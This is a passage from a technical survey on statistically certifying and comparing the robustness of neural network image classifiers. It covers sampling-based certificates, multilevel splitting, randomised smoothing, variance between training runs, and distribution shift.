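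The number of draws depends on δ only through its logarithm, so raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra draws. Going from 99% to 99.9% took 1.36 times as many draws, while halving η took 2.76 times as many. Both figures come from one network, one dataset and one compiler, but the logarithmic dependence holds generally, and it makes strict error levels practical on hundreds of separate inputs.

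PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as ProCerDCL at the same numerical settings, even though PROVERO's guarantee is weaker. Li and colleagues also made a version of ProCerDCL that always answers, as PROVERO does. This version is the fairer comparison, and PROVERO needed 2.3 to 2.4 times as many draws as it did.

At θ = 0.1%, ProCerDCL accepted 817 of 840 image-compiler pairs, rejected 4 and left 19 inconclusive. Li and colleagues also reproduced a known compiler bug that substituted a cruder method of resampling images. The bug changed 0.52% of predictions on clean test images but 6.5% on perturbed ones. On all 30 images tested, ProCerDCL rejected the faulty version, after a median of about 1,000 draws, and accepted the repaired one.

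An acceptance lets an engineer reuse earlier results. If the original and compiled networks disagree on at most a fraction θ of the perturbations at an input, their failure shares differ by at most θ, so adding θ to an estimate for the original gives one that holds for the compiled network. A proof of local robustness doesn't carry over this way, because a single disagreement could be an adversarial example that the proof had ruled out for the original.

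### Errors too rare for plain sampling

If only one perturbation in a trillion causes an error, plain sampling would need about a trillion draws to find one. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a technique from the 1950s called *multilevel splitting*. Let s(x′) be the highest score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that an error means s ≥ 0. Choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, and take L₀ to be minus infinity, so that every perturbation starts above it. Then

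P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

No factor on the right has to be small. The method works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and set L₁ so that a tenth of them reach it.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy by a random walk that refuses any step below the current level.
4. Set the next level in the same way, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

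Each full round multiplies the estimate by one tenth, so twelve rounds are enough to reach one in a trillion. If there are no errors, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero.

They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 safety properties that exact verifiers had already proved or disproved. The network could violate 172 of them. Plain random sampling missed 8 of these violations even with ten billion samples per property, while splitting found all 172, usually in about 3 seconds per property instead of 3 minutes. Any error that splitting finds is a counterexample, but its estimate of the error probability is not guaranteed to be accurate, because the copies start out identical and the random walks may not separate them fully. The method gives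 no bound on the chance that it misses a cluster of errors entirely.

Splitting is also too slow to run on thousands of inputs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, run it on a few and predict the rest. For every input, their program ACE draws 200 perturbations, computes the mean and standard deviation of s, and reads off the chance of an error from a normal curve. It then fits a line that corrects these rough values to match the splitting results. On computer-generated handwritten characters, with 800 inputs and splitting on 60 of them, the results for one network were:

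| Tolerance θ | Inputs that pass | Standard deviation over 30 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 95.0% | 0.4 points |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 86.4% | 0.9 points |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 73.5% | 2.8 points |

Splitting alone covered about 70 inputs in slightly more time, and its results varied more. Plain sampling covered 25 inputs and found no errors at the two stricter tolerances. Small standard deviations don't rule out a bias that every repeat shares, such as bias from a poorly fitted line, so these figures are estimates without a stated error rate.

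The network loses more than 21 points between the loosest and strictest tolerances. Two networks that tie at 10⁻⁵ could therefore differ widely at 10⁻¹⁵, and plain sampling would never reveal the difference.

### Randomised smoothing

Random draws can also certify robustness to the worst perturbation, but only for a modified classifier. *Randomised smoothing*, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of many copies of an image. The smoothed classifier g predicts the class that the original network f assigns most often. If f assigns that class to the noisy copies with probability p > 1/2, then g makes the same prediction for every image within an L2 distance of

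σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the distance is 0.58.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. Of all the regions that contain a share p of the cloud, the one that loses the most is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the movement. It keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), so an attacker who moves the image by r cannot reduce the share below this, whatever f is. This lower bound stays above one half until r reaches σ Φ⁻¹(p).

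The engineer doesn't know p, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit from random draws. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 draws per image at an error level of 0.1%, but most images don't need that many. To certify a distance of 0.25 with σ = 0.25, the engineer must show that p is above 84.1%. A gambler with the best bet reaches the required 1,000 units after about 120 draws on average if p is 95%, and after about 24,000 if p is 85%. An anytime-valid test can therefore stop early on the clear images, leaving more computing time for the close ones.

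For this purpose, the share of bad perturbations is the right way to compare f with an alternative. Baluta and colleagues point out that a smoothed network can be correct even if f has an adversarial example very close to the input, and is wrong if f misclassifies most noisy copies of the input. They advise choosing the original network with the smaller share of bad perturbations, regardless of its critical radius.

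The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so the deployed system has to average f's outputs over noisy copies of the input for every prediction. It also gives only a lower bound on the critical radius of g, so certifying that smoothed A is more robust than smoothed B still requires attacks on smoothed B to bound its radius from above.

### Whether rare errors matter

The main objection to random perturbations is that they miss errors an attacker can easily find. Suppose that a network's score is the sum of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the same direction changes the score by 784ε. Random shifts mostly cancel, so the change has a standard deviation of only about 16ε. If the correct class leads by ten standard deviations, the chance that a random perturbation causes an error is below 10⁻²¹, but an attacker can cause one by shifting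 every pixel by only about a fifth of ε.

Real networks show the same pattern. ProCerDCL's searches accepted perturbation sizes several times larger than those at which an attack had already found an error on the same images. Webb and colleagues concede that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are.

Zhang and colleagues reply that in many applications the perturbations are random. A camera on a bumpy road is subject to random blur, not the worst possible blur. If it met one random perturbation per second, an error with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ would occur about once in 32 million years. They compare this to a wireless network, where engineers accept that a few messages will get lost.

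That reply is convincing only if the random perturbations resemble the ones the system will encounter, and independent noise on every pixel rarely does. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained to resist worst-case pixel changes. The adversarially trained network did better under blurring, passing on 18.8% of images compared with 3.4% for the ordinary network. But the ordinary network did better under rotations of up to 35 degrees, passing on 32.0% compared with 15.4%, so it would be the better choice for a camera that tends to tilt.

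## Whether the result extends to training methods and new data

A certificate that network A is more robust than network B applies to those two trained networks, but researchers usually want to know whether A's training method produces more robust networks than B's. Most training methods start from random weights and process the examples in random order, so each run gives a different network. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order.

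To compare training methods, a researcher has to train several networks with each method, because the unit of sampling is the training run, not the input. Testing one network per method on a million inputs still gives a sample of one run per method.

### Ten runs of the same method

Le and Cao trained ten small ResNet4 networks on MNIST and another ten to recognize frost in photographs of Mars from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The networks within each group differed only in their seed. Le and Cao tested every network in a group on the same 100 images and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to five minutes for each proof. The table gives the results for all three MNIST values of ε and three of the six Mars values.

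| Images | ε | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation between runs | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

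The last column comes from splitting the 100 images in half. A high correlation means that a network whose seed gives it a good result on one half also tends to do well on the other. Accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars.

Le and Cao compared these spreads with the largest gains in the eleven papers they surveyed. The MNIST spread was significantly larger than every gain. The largest Mars spread, 11.8 points, was significantly larger than the second-highest gain, 8.5 points (p = 0.046), but not significantly larger than the highest, 9.85 points (p = 0.17). They concluded that gains reported without confidence intervals are unconvincing, and that the network from the best seed may not remain the best on new data.

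### How much of the spread is real

With 100 images and an average of 54%, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 5 points. Variances add, so sampling error accounts for at most 25 of the 835 squared points of variance on MNIST. The remaining standard deviation is 28.5 points, so the MNIST networks differ by more than sampling error can explain.

The Mars results are less clear. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) estimates the real variation between runs by subtracting the variance they would show if their errors on different images were independent. Across 60,000 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the estimate for the underlying distribution was only 0.033. For the Mars networks at ε = 0.0006, the same subtraction leaves a standard deviation of between 3.4 and 5.9 points, depending on how much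 the images vary in difficulty.

The weak correlation at that ε is therefore part of the same problem. With only 50 images in each half, sampling error can reach 7 points, which hides a real spread of about 4. The correlation of 0.31 is also very imprecise because it comes from only ten networks, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.79. The significant result for Mars is weak too, because it uses the largest of six standard deviations, and the other five were between 4.9 and 6.3 points.

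The experiment's design explains part of the contrast with accuracy. Le and Cao stopped each run once its test accuracy reached a threshold (99.4% for MNIST), which kept the accuracies close together. Stopping early may also have increased the spread in robustness. In Jordan's experiments, networks trained for 4 passes through the data varied far more in accuracy than those trained for 64.

The MNIST figures also come from a steep part of the robustness curve. As ε rises from 0.006 to 0.008, the average share proved robust falls by about 30 points per 0.001. A network whose critical radii are all 0.001 larger than another's would score roughly 30 points higher at ε = 0.007, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of only about a seventh in critical radius. Some of that spread may reflect how easy each network is to verify, because Le and Cao counted only inputs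 that were proved robust.

### Networks trained to be robust

Le and Cao used ordinary training, but the papers they surveyed aim to improve certified robustness. Networks trained for that purpose seem to vary much less. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) ran six certified training methods with three seeds each on five combinations of dataset and ε. All 30 standard deviations in certified accuracy were between 0.03 and 0.68 points.

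Their six methods include CROWN-IBP and SABR, which produced the gains of 9.85 and 7.26 points in Le and Cao's survey. Neither had a standard deviation above 0.62 points. Adversarially trained networks also varied little in accuracy under attack. The standard deviation was 0.15 points over five runs in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) and 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025).

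Three runs give a poor estimate of any one standard deviation, but 30 standard deviations are unlikely to all be small by chance. Le and Cao are right that papers should report intervals, but the spread of their MNIST networks is the wrong measure for judging gains from certified training. The evidence from *CTBENCH* does not cover some approaches in their survey, such as randomised smoothing.

Uneven tuning may be a bigger problem for these papers than unlucky seeds, and training more networks with badly chosen settings would not have corrected it. When Mao and colleagues tuned older methods as carefully as newer ones, the newer methods' advantage shrank. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 0.52 points to 0.10 on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and from 10.4 points to 8.4 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

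Variation between runs still matters for small gains. Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference from earlier results as significant if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw across three seeds. With that standard deviation, two single runs of the same method would differ by more than 0.5 points almost half the time.

### Planning the number of runs

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, use a two-level model that also works for robustness. Let σ be the standard deviation of true robustness between runs of one method. If each network is tested on m fresh inputs, its score has variance

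τ² = σ² + v/m,

where v is the variance of a single yes-or-no result. With n runs per method, the difference between the two averages has variance 2τ²/n. For 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the required number of runs per method is about

n = 12.4 τ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the true gap between the methods.

| Standard deviation of a run's score (τ) | Runs per method, 7-point gap | Runs per method, 2-point gap |
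|---|---|---|
| 28.9 points (MNIST, ε = 0.007) | 211 | 2,580 |
| 11.8 points (Mars, ε = 0.0009) | 36 | 431 |
| 6.0 points (Mars, ε = 0.0003) | 10 | 112 |
| 0.7 points (certified training) | under 5 | under 5 |

Knopov and Shvai advise using at least five runs even when their formula gives a smaller number, because such formulas are unreliable for very small samples.

Testing more inputs reduces only v/m. In the first row, testing each network on 10,000 images instead of 100 would reduce the number of runs needed from 211 to 205. With one run per method, even unlimited inputs would not help, since two networks from the same method would typically differ by about 30 points.

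When runs vary this much, the researcher should test fewer inputs per network and train more networks. If training one network takes T times as much compute as checking one input, total compute is lowest with m = √(vT/σ²) inputs per network. For the MNIST networks with T = 100, m is about 17. The comparison then needs about 240 runs per method instead of 211, but uses a third less compute overall. With certified training, by contrast, runs differ by about half a point, so sampling error dominates until each network is tested on thousands of inputs.

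The researcher should average each network's results and compare the averages, for example with a t-test. Treating ten networks with 100 inputs each as 1,000 independent results ignores the variation between runs. Knopov and Shvai simulated 95% intervals calculated this way. When runs varied most, the intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, however many runs there were.

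Researchers usually test every network on the same images. The spread of the scores then already includes the relevant sampling error, so they can use it directly as τ. But the conclusion applies only to those images, and if the images happen to suit one method, researchers cannot detect this by doing more runs.

### Estimating the spread from a pilot

The formula requires τ, which the researcher can estimate from a few pilot runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds, and Knopov and Shvai suggest four to six per method. Small pilots often miss the occasional bad run, so they underestimate τ and make the main experiment too small. Knopov and Shvai tried pilots of five runs per method on a public collection of 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks. Their equivalence tests were designed for 80% power but reached only 60% to 66%. Replacing the estimated variance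 with its upper 80% confidence limit, which is about 1.7 times as large, raised power to between 78% and 80%.

A comparison with too few runs can miss a real difference, as an example from another area shows. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) found no significant difference in one environment with five seeds per method, but with fifteen it found a significant difference against every competing method. It estimated that the test had a 33% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference with five seeds and an 84% chance with fifteen.

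Changing only the random seed between training runs may understate the variation in results. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that random initial weights contributed much less variance than the split of the data into training and test sets. A claim that a method works better on new training data therefore needs runs on different training samples.

### Reusing the test set to choose a network

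The certificates in earlier sections assume that the engineer fixed both networks before drawing the test inputs. If the engineer trains ten equally robust networks, tests each on its own 100 inputs and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 7.5 points too high on average. Testing all ten on the same inputs usually reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reported certified accuracies of 74% and 86.8% for two MNIST networks trained with IBP. When the researchers repeated the training with ten seeds, each figure was the highest of the ten, because the researchers had tuned the settings on the original seed. The spread across seeds was too small to change the paper's conclusions.

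Kaulen and colleagues say that tuning on the test set seems to be common in certified training, and they did the same to keep their results comparable. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 using a validation set, a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The resulting networks almost always did worse on the test set. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. That conclusion may be too strong, because training on fewer images could explain part of the drop.

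The simplest solution is to choose the networks on one set of inputs and certify the comparison on another. If no fresh inputs are available, the engineer can divide the error level by the number of candidates. With 300 candidates for A, the paired test in the running example then needs about 580 inputs instead of 183. This correction requires a list of candidates fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a search that uses test results to decide which network to train next.

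### Inputs from a different distribution

A certificate for one input distribution may be wrong for another. Suppose network A leads network B by 11 points on daytime images and trails by 9 points on night-time images. If 80% of the images are daytime images, A leads by 7 points overall. If that share falls below 45%, B is more robust.

An engineer who knows the new mix can reweight the results for each group. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies classifiers that can decline to answer, tried this when the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%. Exact reweighting raised the precision of the system's answers from 75% to 94%, but the system then answered fewer requests. Reweighting did not help when the inputs looked the same but their correct answers had changed.

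If the new mix is unknown, the engineer can test each group separately and certify A only if every test shows that A is more robust. A is then more robust under any mix of those groups, and the tests need no correction for multiple testing because all of them must pass. The certificate doesn't cover a new kind of image, such as fog, or a change within a group.

If the data distribution changes in an arbitrary way, let Λ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. Each paired difference lies between −1 and 1, so the gap between the two networks can change by at most 2Λ. A true lead of 7 points is guaranteed to remain only if Λ is below 3.5%, which an engineer can rarely show for photographs.

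Another measure of change is the transport distance, the average distance that images from the old distribution must move to match the new one. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses it to bound a network's average loss on new data, assuming that the relation between images and their correct classes stays the same. A similar bound holds for critical radii. If an image moves by a distance w and its class stays the same, its critical radius changes by at most w, if misclassified images are given a radius of zero. The gap between two networks' average radii therefore changes by at most twice the transport distance. But ordinary changes are large compared with critical radii. Darkening every pixel by 0.1 moves an image several times farther than the critical radii of many networks.

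Networks that perform alike on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and estimated that the standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points for ordinary photographs but 0.257 for sketches of the same kinds of objects. Mao and colleagues found that two kinds of robust training, adversarial and certified, helped with blur and noise but did poorly on changes in brightness and contrast.

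### Certified robustness and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure. The true class of an image is unknown when a deployed network receives it, so a verifier can prove only that small changes to the received image will not change the prediction. If an attacker has already altered the image, the certified prediction may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

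Unknown classes don't affect R(A) and R(B), because the engineer measures both on clean images with known classes. But R(A) = 62% is a probability for randomly drawn images. An attacker who can choose which image to alter will look for one on which the network isn't robust, and needs only one. A has fewer such images than B, but they are still 38% of all images.

Attackers can also ignore the chosen limit on perturbations. A proof for L∞ changes of up to 0.03 does not cover changing a single pixel from black to white. Converting a proof to another norm can weaken it greatly. For a 784-pixel image, an L2 radius of 0.58 guarantees safety only against L∞ changes of up to about 0.02. Cullen and colleagues note that limits of this kind are also unlikely to cover rotations. Other threats, such as stealing the model or planting a hidden trigger during training, do not involve altering the input.

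Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent, so that they neglect other defences. They also respond to the view that today's certificates are meant for technical users, saying that other people will eventually rely on them. Their warning about complacency is plausible, but they support it mainly by analogy with data privacy, where companies may use formal guarantees as advertising. The warning is a good reason to state the perturbation limit next to every certificate, but not to choose the less robust network.
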